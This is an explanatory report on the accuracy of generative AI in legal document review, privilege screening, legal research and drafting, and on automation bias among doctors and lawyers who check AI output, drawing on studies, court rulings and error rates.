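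Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the team checked its work in the standard way, by sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated its recall at 100%. The check could not detect relevant documents that a reviewer had read and wrongly rejected, and the software had also learned from those mistakes. A lawyer who trusted that estimate would have vouched for a search that missed more than a third of the relevant documents. To catch such errors, a team has to sample the whole collection, including documents that people have already rejected.

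The expert's coding was also an imperfect standard. After the first test, he looked again at 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and aiR had marked relevant, this time with access to aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten to relevant, and Cameron adds that he moved six more to borderline. Keeling sees the ten as documents that the tool helped a person find. Cameron argues that, because no second expert checked the changes, the test cannot show whether the expert was correcting mistakes or was just persuaded by aiR's reasons. The researchers also did not test whether those reasons could change his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

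Both points are fair, but the ten changes hardly affect aiR's score. If all ten were correct, it found 74 of 83 relevant documents (89%) instead of 64 of 73 (88%). The larger uncertainty is that another competent expert might have judged a different set of documents relevant. Of the documents that either the expert or the contract lawyers called relevant, only 32% were called relevant by both. Cormack and Grossman cite earlier studies in which agreement between professional reviewers, measured the same way, ranged from 16% to 35%. When one expert judged the same documents at different times, agreement was between 60% and 81%.

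Most of those commenting on the study have something to sell or defend. Keeling's summary is on Relativity's own blog, and the company promotes the 98% reduction in hours in its *Putting Gen AI to the Test*. Cormack and Grossman developed a rival method, a classifier that learns from a limited sample. They trained it on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions and found that it did about as well as aiR, using very little computing power. Redgrave gave them the data for this check but has kept its instructions for aiR confidential, so outsiders cannot repeat the aiR half of the experiment. The opioid litigation was also heavily publicised, and an LLM may do less well on a dispute absent from its training data.

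Keeling also worked on a smaller test of aiR with a client company and a discovery vendor. They compared aiR's decisions on 1,600 documents from one of the client's past legal matters with those of human reviewers. The published results were 83.9% recall and 84.7% precision. Results varied by document type, and aiR was less consistent at sorting documents by legal issue.

Precision, like a medical test's positive predictive value, rises with prevalence, so a precision of 85% instead of 29% does not necessarily mean that aiR worked better on those documents. With the same error rates as in the Redgrave sample, aiR's precision would be about 84% in a collection where half the documents were relevant. A different definition of relevance could also have made the task easier. A lawyer planning a review therefore cannot use either figure to predict aiR's precision and needs a sample from the actual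 case.

### Screening for privilege

A party keeps any relevant document that the review misses, but it hands the opponent any privileged document that the privilege screen misses. If 2% of the 21,397 flagged documents in the earlier example were privileged, a screen with 95% recall would miss about 21 of them.

Privilege is also hard to judge from a document's text alone. An email in which an employee asks the company's lawyer for legal advice may be privileged, while a business email merely copied to the lawyer may not be. The software needs information about who the lawyers are and what role they were playing.

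Lawyers can use an LLM for this work or train a classifier. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) notes that a classifier may cost less but does not give a detailed reason for each decision. Lawyers who use cloud-based tools also have to check whether the supplier keeps confidential client documents or trains models on them.

Good accuracy figures are scarce. Amazon Web Services launched legal features for its Quick workspace in November 2026 and told reporters the features would support privilege assessment. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, found no error rate for this work in the launch announcements. Amazon says attorneys keep control of the decision. This protects the client only if attorneys also check the documents the software has cleared, because the dangerous errors are among them.

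Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 502(b), a party that discloses a privileged document by mistake keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. Under Rule 502(d), a court can order that disclosure will not waive privilege, however careless it was. The parties in James v. Cerebras agreed to such an order.

Judge John Bates refused to impose a broad order of that kind in another case in July 2026 because the plaintiffs objected. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) reports his concern that a party might demand a document back long after its opponent had relied on it. Without such an order, a party may have to show that its privilege screening was reasonable, so it should keep records of how it tested the software. Even if the party gets the document back, the other side will still know what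 it read.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Early in 2026, no court had declared it reasonable to use generative AI to decide which documents were relevant, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*. The first important ruling came on June 30, in an antitrust case against LinkedIn in the Northern District of California. LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 search strings, then have aiR, a generative AI tool, make the final relevance decisions on the remaining 204,444 documents. People would check samples from each category.

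The plaintiffs asked Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler to ban the search strings, require LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of 19 employees, and make the company disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human reviewers. She refused all three requests. The files of two employees alone came to about 800 gigabytes, and the plaintiffs had not shown that any string was too narrow. She did order the two sides to discuss the strings.

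Beeler treated aiR as "a form of Technology Assisted Review" (TAR). The parties' agreement on electronic documents required them to disclose any use of TAR, and LinkedIn had done so. Lawyers call an inquiry into how the other side ran its search "discovery on discovery", and courts generally allow it only if there is evidence of a specific failure. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes Beeler's conclusion that the number of documents was not enough to justify such an inquiry.

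Peck calls this the first federal decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. The acceptance is weak because the plaintiffs never objected to that part of the plan, and the order does not bind other courts. An English tribunal had been more cautious in December 2025, when it approved of AI-assisted review as a supplement to human review with rigorous checks.

Under Beeler's ruling, an opponent must show that something is missing before it can demand the elusion figure. This is difficult because only the party that holds the discarded documents can measure elusion. The opponent can still look for gaps, for example by comparing the documents it received with those from other sources, or by checking for email threads that stop abruptly.

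Other rulings that summer gave opponents more access. Two days after Beeler signed her order, another magistrate judge in the same district ruled in a dispute between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Uber, which was using a trained model. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that Uber had to produce 300 documents chosen at random from those its reviewers had marked irrelevant in the first training set. The FTC could then check whether Uber had taught the software too narrow a definition of relevance. The judge refused to raise the recall target from 75% to 85%, because Uber had only 11 days left to finish.

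In the case where Judge Bates refused the broad privilege order, he allowed TAR only with validation and a protocol agreed in advance. Otherwise, he said, discovery would be "a black box". The Cerebras agreement went further by requiring any party using AI to disclose the model's version, its instructions and later changes to them, and the results of a sample of the discarded documents.

An opponent is therefore most likely to get these figures by asking for them before the review starts. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) argues this, noting that the LinkedIn parties negotiated their agreement in 2023, without provisions for AI review, and never tried to amend it. A later challenge needs to identify a particular search term, missing set of files or training error.

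It is less clear whether an opponent can demand the instructions given to an LLM. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, compare them to the written guidance lawyers give human reviewers, which courts generally protect as attorney work product. They say courts may not apply the same reasoning to AI. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to disclose an expert witness's prompts, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026). The district court put that order on hold. Prompts that shape an expert's evidence also raise a different issue from prompts that sort documents.

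### Does LLM review need new validation?

In *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter supports Beeler's approach. It argues that an LLM is just another predictive engine in the same workflow, because lawyers still define the task, apply the software to the documents and validate the results.

The main argument for new rules is that an LLM's decisions can vary. A classifier normally gives the same document the same score every time once lawyers stop training it, but an LLM can give different answers to the same question because most systems choose words with some randomness. The supplier may also replace the model, and a small change to the instructions can affect decisions across the whole collection.

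Testing a random sample deals with part of the problem that an AI review can give different results each time it is run. If lawyers save the decisions from one run, test a sample of them and use the same decisions for production, the sample measures the review they actually carried out, even though another run might have produced slightly different results. But the test is weak evidence of how well a second run would perform on new documents or with different instructions. If a team repeated a review of 100,000 documents and 2% of the decisions changed, 2,000 documents would switch between relevant and not relevant, even if overall recall stayed the same.

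Neither Arnold & Porter nor ACEDS gives figures for how often this happens with a real review tool. A team can measure it by running the same sample several times and counting the changes, especially among documents near the cut-off. The team should also record the model version and instructions, and revalidate the results if either changes. The Cerebras agreement covers part of this by requiring parties to disclose a change in the instructions within three business days. These steps are sensible additions to ordinary TAR validation.

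Output that has no yes-or-no answer is harder to check. Recall and precision measure whether aiR put a document in the right category, but not whether its explanation was sound. Cameron points out that they also don't measure the soundness of the case summaries and chronologies that lawyers now produce with the same kind of software. A citation can show that the model used the right document, but a lawyer still has to read the document to check whether the output represents it accurately.

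## Using AI for legal research and drafting

A lawyer using an LLM for research types a question, such as whether an employer has to accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult, and gets a written answer with citations. The lawyer needs to check the answer against the authorities, meaning the court decisions, statutes and rules that a judge may rely on. The answer can go almost straight into a memo or a brief (a written argument to a court), along with any mistakes the lawyer has missed.

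### How the tool finds an answer

An LLM without retrieval answers from patterns it learned in training. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking for the year of a court decision. If the case is obscure, the training data may contain little or nothing about it, but the model can still produce a plausible year.

*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) also found citation errors in models' essay answers. An annotator checked every law and precedent the models mentioned. In 66.9% of mentions of precedents and 14.8% of mentions of laws, the name or number matched nothing real or the quotation contradicted the source. Every model's error rate fell when it was given the text of the laws.

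In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first searches a legal database, then answers from what it finds. It typically converts the question into a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning, finds passages with similar numbers, and adds those passages to the model's prompt. The model then writes an answer with links to the documents.

The search can still return the wrong documents, because text that resembles the question may have no legal bearing on it. When Magesh's team asked one tool about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. A different tool, asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law. To search well, the tool would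 have had to identify the legal issue first, which is often what the lawyer needs help with.

### Four kinds of error

Invented cases are the best-known error. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in Mata v. Avianca for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). The other examples below come from Magesh and colleagues' tests of two research tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI.

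| Error | Example | Does retrieval reduce it? | How a lawyer finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | ChatGPT made up the cases in Mata v. Avianca | Yes, greatly | Look for the case in a legal database |
| Invented quotation or provision | Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist | Partly | Compare the words with the source |
| Real case that does not support the point | Westlaw's tool cited Robers v. United States for the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided | Only a little | Read the case |
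| Real case since overruled | Lexis+ AI presented a California decision, Arturo D., as good law and cited the case that had overruled it | Only if the tool also checks later decisions | Check the case's status and read the later decision |

Retrieval helps most with invented cases because the model can copy names and citations from real documents. It also gives the model real wording to quote, though the model can still misquote it. Even when the model retrieves the right case, it can misread it, for example by presenting one side's argument as the court's decision. Westlaw's tool made this kind of mistake with a dispute over the online game Second Life. It credited the court with recognising players' intellectual property, when the court was only describing an announcement by the defendant.

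Checking that a cited case exists and is still good law would not catch all of these errors. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the old test. A lawyer would have had to read the case and know the later law to notice the error.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging research tools by whether each authority they cite supports the claim attached to it for the right jurisdiction, date and stage of the case. This is a better test than whether the links work. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

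### Error rates in commercial tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later select the ones the tools answered badly. Between March and May 2024, they put the questions to three commercial products and to GPT-4 without retrieval, then graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. It counted as incomplete if it did not address the question or gave correct information without a citation.

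| Tool | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 18% | 17% | About a fifth |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 25% | 33% | About 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 62% | 17% | Nearly half |

The last column shows why a low hallucination rate can mislead a buyer. Ask Practical Law AI had a similar hallucination rate to Lexis+ AI, but it seldom gave a complete answer. Westlaw's hallucination rate was higher partly because its answers were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and even a single error counted against an answer.

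GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). The researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so a more cautious prompt might have produced fewer errors. The comparison still suggests that retrieval helped, though much less than vendors had claimed. A Thomson Reuters executive, for example, had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

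Better retrieval would have fixed only some of the errors. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning mistakes contributed to 61% of the Westlaw hallucinations. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspected that the software removed citations to overruled cases after writing the answer. If so, it left the false statement in the text but removed the citation, which was the lawyer's easiest way to discover the error.

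The researchers chose difficult questions, including some based on false assumptions, so these rates do not show how often ordinary legal research will go wrong. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the products are also out of date, and reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a more recent Westlaw tool. The brief shows that errors still happen, but a single case cannot be used to estimate how often.

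A later independent test gives some idea of the progress. In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* gave half the marks for accuracy. The rest were 40% for the quality of the cited sources and 10% for presentation, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi scored 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to the company's press release on Business Wire.

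In the 2024 test, the best tool answered 65% of questions accurately. The rise to 80% is encouraging, but it does not measure how much the tools improved, because the two tests used different products, questions and scoring. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the Vals study did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, which dominate the market. vLex withdrew its Vincent AI before publication, saying the test was not designed for enterprise tools. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) still cites Magesh and colleagues' figure of about one query in six as evidence that legal tools with retrieval make errors.

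The underlying models have become stronger. The best model scored 88.56% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026). But most LegalBench tasks give the model the text it has to analyse, so a high score does not show that a research product will find the right case. A law firm choosing a tool can learn more by testing it on questions its own lawyers have already researched, just as a careful hospital tests software on its own patients.

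### Drafting with and without AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial from the summer of 2023 in which 60 law students drafted a complaint, a contract, a client memo and a section of an employee handbook, with or without GPT-4. Students using GPT-4 finished the tasks 12% to 32% faster, but the quality of their work hardly changed. On a 4-point scale, the differences ranged from a gain of 0.24 to a loss of 0.07. Where GPT-4 improved quality, the weakest students gained the most.

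*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) revised that result by testing newer tools. In October 2024, 127 law students at Minnesota and Michigan each completed six tasks resembling a junior lawyer's work. They did two with Vincent AI (which uses retrieval), two with OpenAI's o1-preview (a model that works through a problem before answering), and two without AI. The researchers assigned the tools at random, and graders marked the work without knowing which tool the student had used.

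Both tools improved quality in four of the six tasks. The gains were 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), which describes the first version of the paper. Both tools improved a legal memo, a motion and the analysis of a complaint. Vincent AI also improved an email to a client, and o1-preview improved a persuasive letter. Neither improved the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the trial.

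Students took 12% to 28% less time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% less with Vincent AI in five of the tasks. The final article reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five tasks. A 37% cut in time would by itself raise output per hour by 59%, so the larger figures presumably also reflect better work.

Much of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* reports that the evidence on accuracy was mixed, and that Vincent AI lowered it in one task. J.J. Prescott, one of the researchers, told Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, that "by and large you're not any worse off using AI". That fairly summarises the overall scores, but a client may care more about a single misstatement of law than about good organisation.

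Law360 reports 3 hallucinations in the work done with Vincent AI, 11 with o1-preview and 4 without AI. If every student finished, each group produced about 254 pieces of work. Assuming no piece contained more than one hallucination, roughly 1%, 4% and 2% contained one. The difference between 3 and 4 is too small to be meaningful, and the higher count for o1-preview could also be due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that retrieval prevents invented authorities.

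The trial shows that AI can improve the quality of legal writing as well as its speed, but not how much of the change since 2023 came from better tools, because the tasks and students also differed. No court or real client depended on the work, so the students may have checked it less carefully than a lawyer would before filing. Schwarcz himself writes in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership, 2026) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than doing the work directly, particularly for highly skilled lawyers.

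### When law professors preferred the AI

In a Stanford-led study, 16 law professors wrote 40 contract law questions typical of first-year students. The professors and two Google products, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered them. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the AI answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers, according to Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*.

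This is strong evidence that AI can explain settled law well. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* presents the study as a test of AI tutoring, which is very different from preparing a case. The professors judged short answers to general questions. They did not test whether the software could find the controlling decision in a particular state, apply it to a client's disputed facts or cite it correctly in a brief. The study also did not measure whether students learned more from the AI answers. The professors may also have preferred some answers for their clear writing, one of the qualities that improved most in the Schwarcz trial.

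### From first question to filed brief

A lawyer can organise the checking like this:

1. **Define the question.** Write down the jurisdiction, the relevant date, the stage of the case and the facts that matter. Ask the tool a neutral question that does not assume the answer.
2. **Ask for a source for every legal claim.** Treat a claim without a citation as unverified, since it may come from an overruled case that the tool has left out.
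3. **Open every authority.** Use a legal database or court records, because asking the same chatbot whether a case is real may only repeat the mistake. The Free Law Project, which published Hicks's guide, builds free tools for checking AI's work against court records.
4. **Read the relevant part of each authority.** Confirm that the point is the court's own ruling and not an argument by one side, a dissent or a summary of what a lower court decided.
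5. **Confirm quotations word for word.** Check the page number and look for missing words that change the meaning.
6. **Confirm current status.** Use a citator, a service that lists later decisions affecting a case, and read any decision that criticises or overrules it. Do the same for older cases that the authority relies on for the point.
7. **Search for contrary authority.** Run a new search for the other side's best argument. Checking the citations in the draft cannot reveal a case that the tool never mentioned.
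8. **Record who checked what.** For each authority, note the checker's name, the date, the page and the claim it supports. Recheck anything that changes afterwards, including passages that someone has asked an AI tool to shorten or rewrite.

A small error rate adds up over a long brief. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is:

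1 − 0.98³⁰ = 0.45, or about 45%

Sampling works well for estimating the quality of a document review, but it does little to protect a brief. If the lawyer checks five of the 30 citations perfectly, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one of the other 25 contains an error. Checking all 30 but catching only 90% of the errors reduces the chance that one remains to about 6%. To reduce it to 1%, the lawyer would have to catch more than 98% of the errors.

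Real errors are not fully independent. If the tool gets the legal issue wrong, it may cite several wrong cases for the same reason. At the same average error rate, more briefs would then be free of errors than if errors were independent, but a brief with one error would be more likely to have others. A lawyer who finds one bad citation should therefore recheck the whole argument around it.

Checking citations also takes time. If each one takes ten minutes, checking 30 takes five hours. That may be more time than the tool saved on the draft, though a lawyer who found the cases without AI would have spent some of those hours reading them anyway.

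## Checking AI output: why reviewers miss errors and what helps

A lawyer can check a citation by opening the case and reading it. Much other AI output is harder to check. A radiologist reviewing a cancer score, or a doctor reviewing a suggested diagnosis, often has only their own judgement to compare it with, and the software may be more accurate. Reviewers can therefore err by accepting wrong output or by rejecting correct output.

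### When review raises accuracy

Suppose the AI is right with probability p. The reviewer wrongly overrides correct output at rate o and corrects wrong output at rate r. The chance that the final answer is right is:

Accuracy after review = p(1 − o) + (1 − p)r

Suppose an AI is right in 92% of cases, and its reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 80 errors. The reviewer corrects 32 of them but also wrongly changes 46 of the 920 correct answers, so accuracy falls from 92% to 90.6%.

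Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means (1 − p)r must be greater than p × o. In this example, the reviewer would have to correct more than 57.5% of the AI's errors. The condition is harder to meet when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 98% of the time and the reviewer still overrode 5% of its correct answers, the reviewer would introduce 49 errors in every 1,000 answers and could correct at most 20.

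The model's most important omission is that some errors do far more harm than others. If the 32 corrections are missed cancers and the 46 new errors are unnecessary follow-up scans, patients are probably better off even though accuracy has fallen. The model also treats o and r as fixed, but they vary with the reviewer, the type of error and the time available. They may also change over the years if reviewers lose the skill to check.

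### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and doctors showed it long before LLMs existed. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the software's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drug treatment in 10%.

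Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms for their 2023 paper *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each scan came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard grade of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

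Sánchez points out that this error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic. Sánchez also describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

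Reviewers can also look less carefully when the AI flags nothing. In a 2026 study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they looked at those cancers less often and for less time when using the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors.

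General training about AI does not reliably prevent reviewers from missing errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

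Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by an average of about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

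### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an LLM's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They judged whether each passage supported the LLM's answer and could then change their own.

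The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The citations helped them accept good advice. When a physician was wrong and the LLM was right, the physician switched to the LLM's answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed supportive and 34% of the time if none did.

Physicians who were right when the LLM was wrong kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the LLM, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. A cited passage can discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. Lawyers face the same problem when a research tool cites a real case that does not support the point.

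These groups are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers would look well supported. A physician who already found an answer persuasive may have been more willing to believe the citation supported it. So the result is good evidence that citations do not guarantee careful checking, but weaker evidence that they caused the mistakes.

### The lung-pathology trial

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, tested a model that helps pathologists diagnose lung tumours from tissue slides. Eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without the model, at least four weeks apart, in a randomly assigned order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. Every pathologist improved, and those with less experience improved most.

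The model alone was right 97.7% of the time. It was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings. The pathologists reached the correct diagnosis in 26 of those (21.7%) and gave the model's wrong answer in 93. In 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so most of these errors were not correct diagnoses that the pathologist changed because of the model.

Pathologists lost far more accuracy by rejecting good advice. The model was right in 5,144 readings, but the pathologist gave a wrong diagnosis in 344 of them. In 324 of the 344, the pathologist had also been wrong when working alone.

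These counts, together with those from the dermatology and mammography experiments, make it possible to fill in the formula:

| Reviewers | AI right (p) | Final answer wrong although the AI was right (o) | AI error corrected (r) | r needed to match the AI alone | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography, inexperienced | 70% | 20% | 20% | 47% | 62% |
| Mammography, very experienced | 70% | 18% | 46% | 41% | 71% |
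| Dermatology | 88% | 10% | 34% | 73% | 83% |
| Lung pathology | 98% | 7% | 22% | Over 100% | 92% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the AI, and only because the researchers had set it to be wrong 30% of the time. In the pathology trial, the reviewers changed so many of the model's correct answers to wrong ones that they would have lowered its accuracy even if they had corrected every error. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave document review had a similar effect when they rejected about a third of the relevant documents the software had found.

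The pathology figures do not justify removing the pathologist. The 120 wrong outputs came from only 15 cases, each read by eight people, so the correction rate could be quite different with other cases. The trial also took place at a single hospital, which had supplied data used to develop the model. The model performed noticeably worse on some tasks when the slides came from other hospitals.

The trial supports the conclusion that this model helps a pathologist who must make the diagnosis. However, a correction rate of 22% is poor support for a hospital's claim that its pathologists protect patients from the model's mistakes.

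### When people and AI together beat both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments used AI that was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

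| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the radiologists' results, though the experiments did not test it directly.

An October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI and almost entirely new studies. AI agents found, read and analysed the 420 papers it includes, which gave 1,955 results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than the better of people alone and AI alone.

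The old and new results agree, which is fairly strong evidence that better models did not eliminate the problem. But these averages mix very different tasks and measures, and the researchers checked only small samples of the AI agents' work. Picking the better performer after seeing the results also makes that standard slightly harder to beat when the two perform similarly. Neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic or law firm.

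### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Showing uncertainty** has the most direct support. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to receive advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with or without warnings. Three of the six cases contained planted errors, as in the earlier Pakistani trial. The warnings gave ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

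That is encouraging, but the trial tested both warnings together. Other LLMs may also detect planted errors more easily than natural mistakes they would make themselves. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing an AI's confidence. Hofmann (*AI-supported clinical decision-making*, 2026) got better results in a computer simulation, but the simulated AI was reliably less confident when it was wrong, and no real clinicians took part.

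The pathology model came close to that ideal, because all 15 cases it got wrong were in the third of cases where it was least confident. The pathologists never saw its confidence, and seeing it might have helped them see where to look harder. But just sending them those cases would not have been enough, because on that third they were right 87.0% of the time with the model's help, while the model alone was right 93.8% of the time.

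**Explanations** have a weaker record. In a randomised experiment published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with advice from systematically biased models. According to Bokov and colleagues, the advice lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the drop. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from explanations. The 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone, but other differences between the experiments could account for that.

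The results are weak partly because many explanations are approximations that separate software computes after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. Sánchez notes that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same output. An explanation is more useful if it points the reviewer to something they can check, such as the exact sentence in a contract.

**Recording one's own judgement first** is sensible and takes little effort, but there is little evidence that it prevents over-reliance. All the dermatologists did this, yet they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis did no better than those who saw it first. The main benefit is that a hospital can count how often the AI leads clinicians to change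 a right answer to a wrong one, which it cannot do if it records only the final decision.

**A second reader for disagreements** should mainly reduce wrongful overrides. The pathologists disagreed with the model in 371 readings (about 7%). If a second reader had settled all of these correctly, accuracy would have risen from 91.7% to 98.2%, slightly above the model alone. The gain would be smaller in practice because second readers also make mistakes. They would also never see the 93 readings in which the pathologist and the model agreed on the wrong diagnosis, so a hospital also needs to check a sample of agreements.

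In the breast-screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, telling second readers whether the first opinion came from a person or AI raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

**Limits on caseload** make sense because fatigue, interruptions and heavy workloads reduce vigilance, but none of these experiments tested a limit. In the lung-pathology trial, the median time per case fell from 95 seconds to 76 with AI. Without a limit, a hospital could use all of the saved time to give each pathologist 25% more cases, leaving no extra time for the doubtful ones.

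**Planted test errors** are wrong outputs that a hospital or firm deliberately shows reviewers and removes before anyone acts on them. The trials used them to study automation bias, but did not test whether planting errors regularly makes reviewers more careful. They are most clearly useful for measuring how many errors reviewers catch.

### Why "a human reviews it" is not enough

Until an organisation has measured r, it does not know whether its human review catches 80% of errors or 8%.

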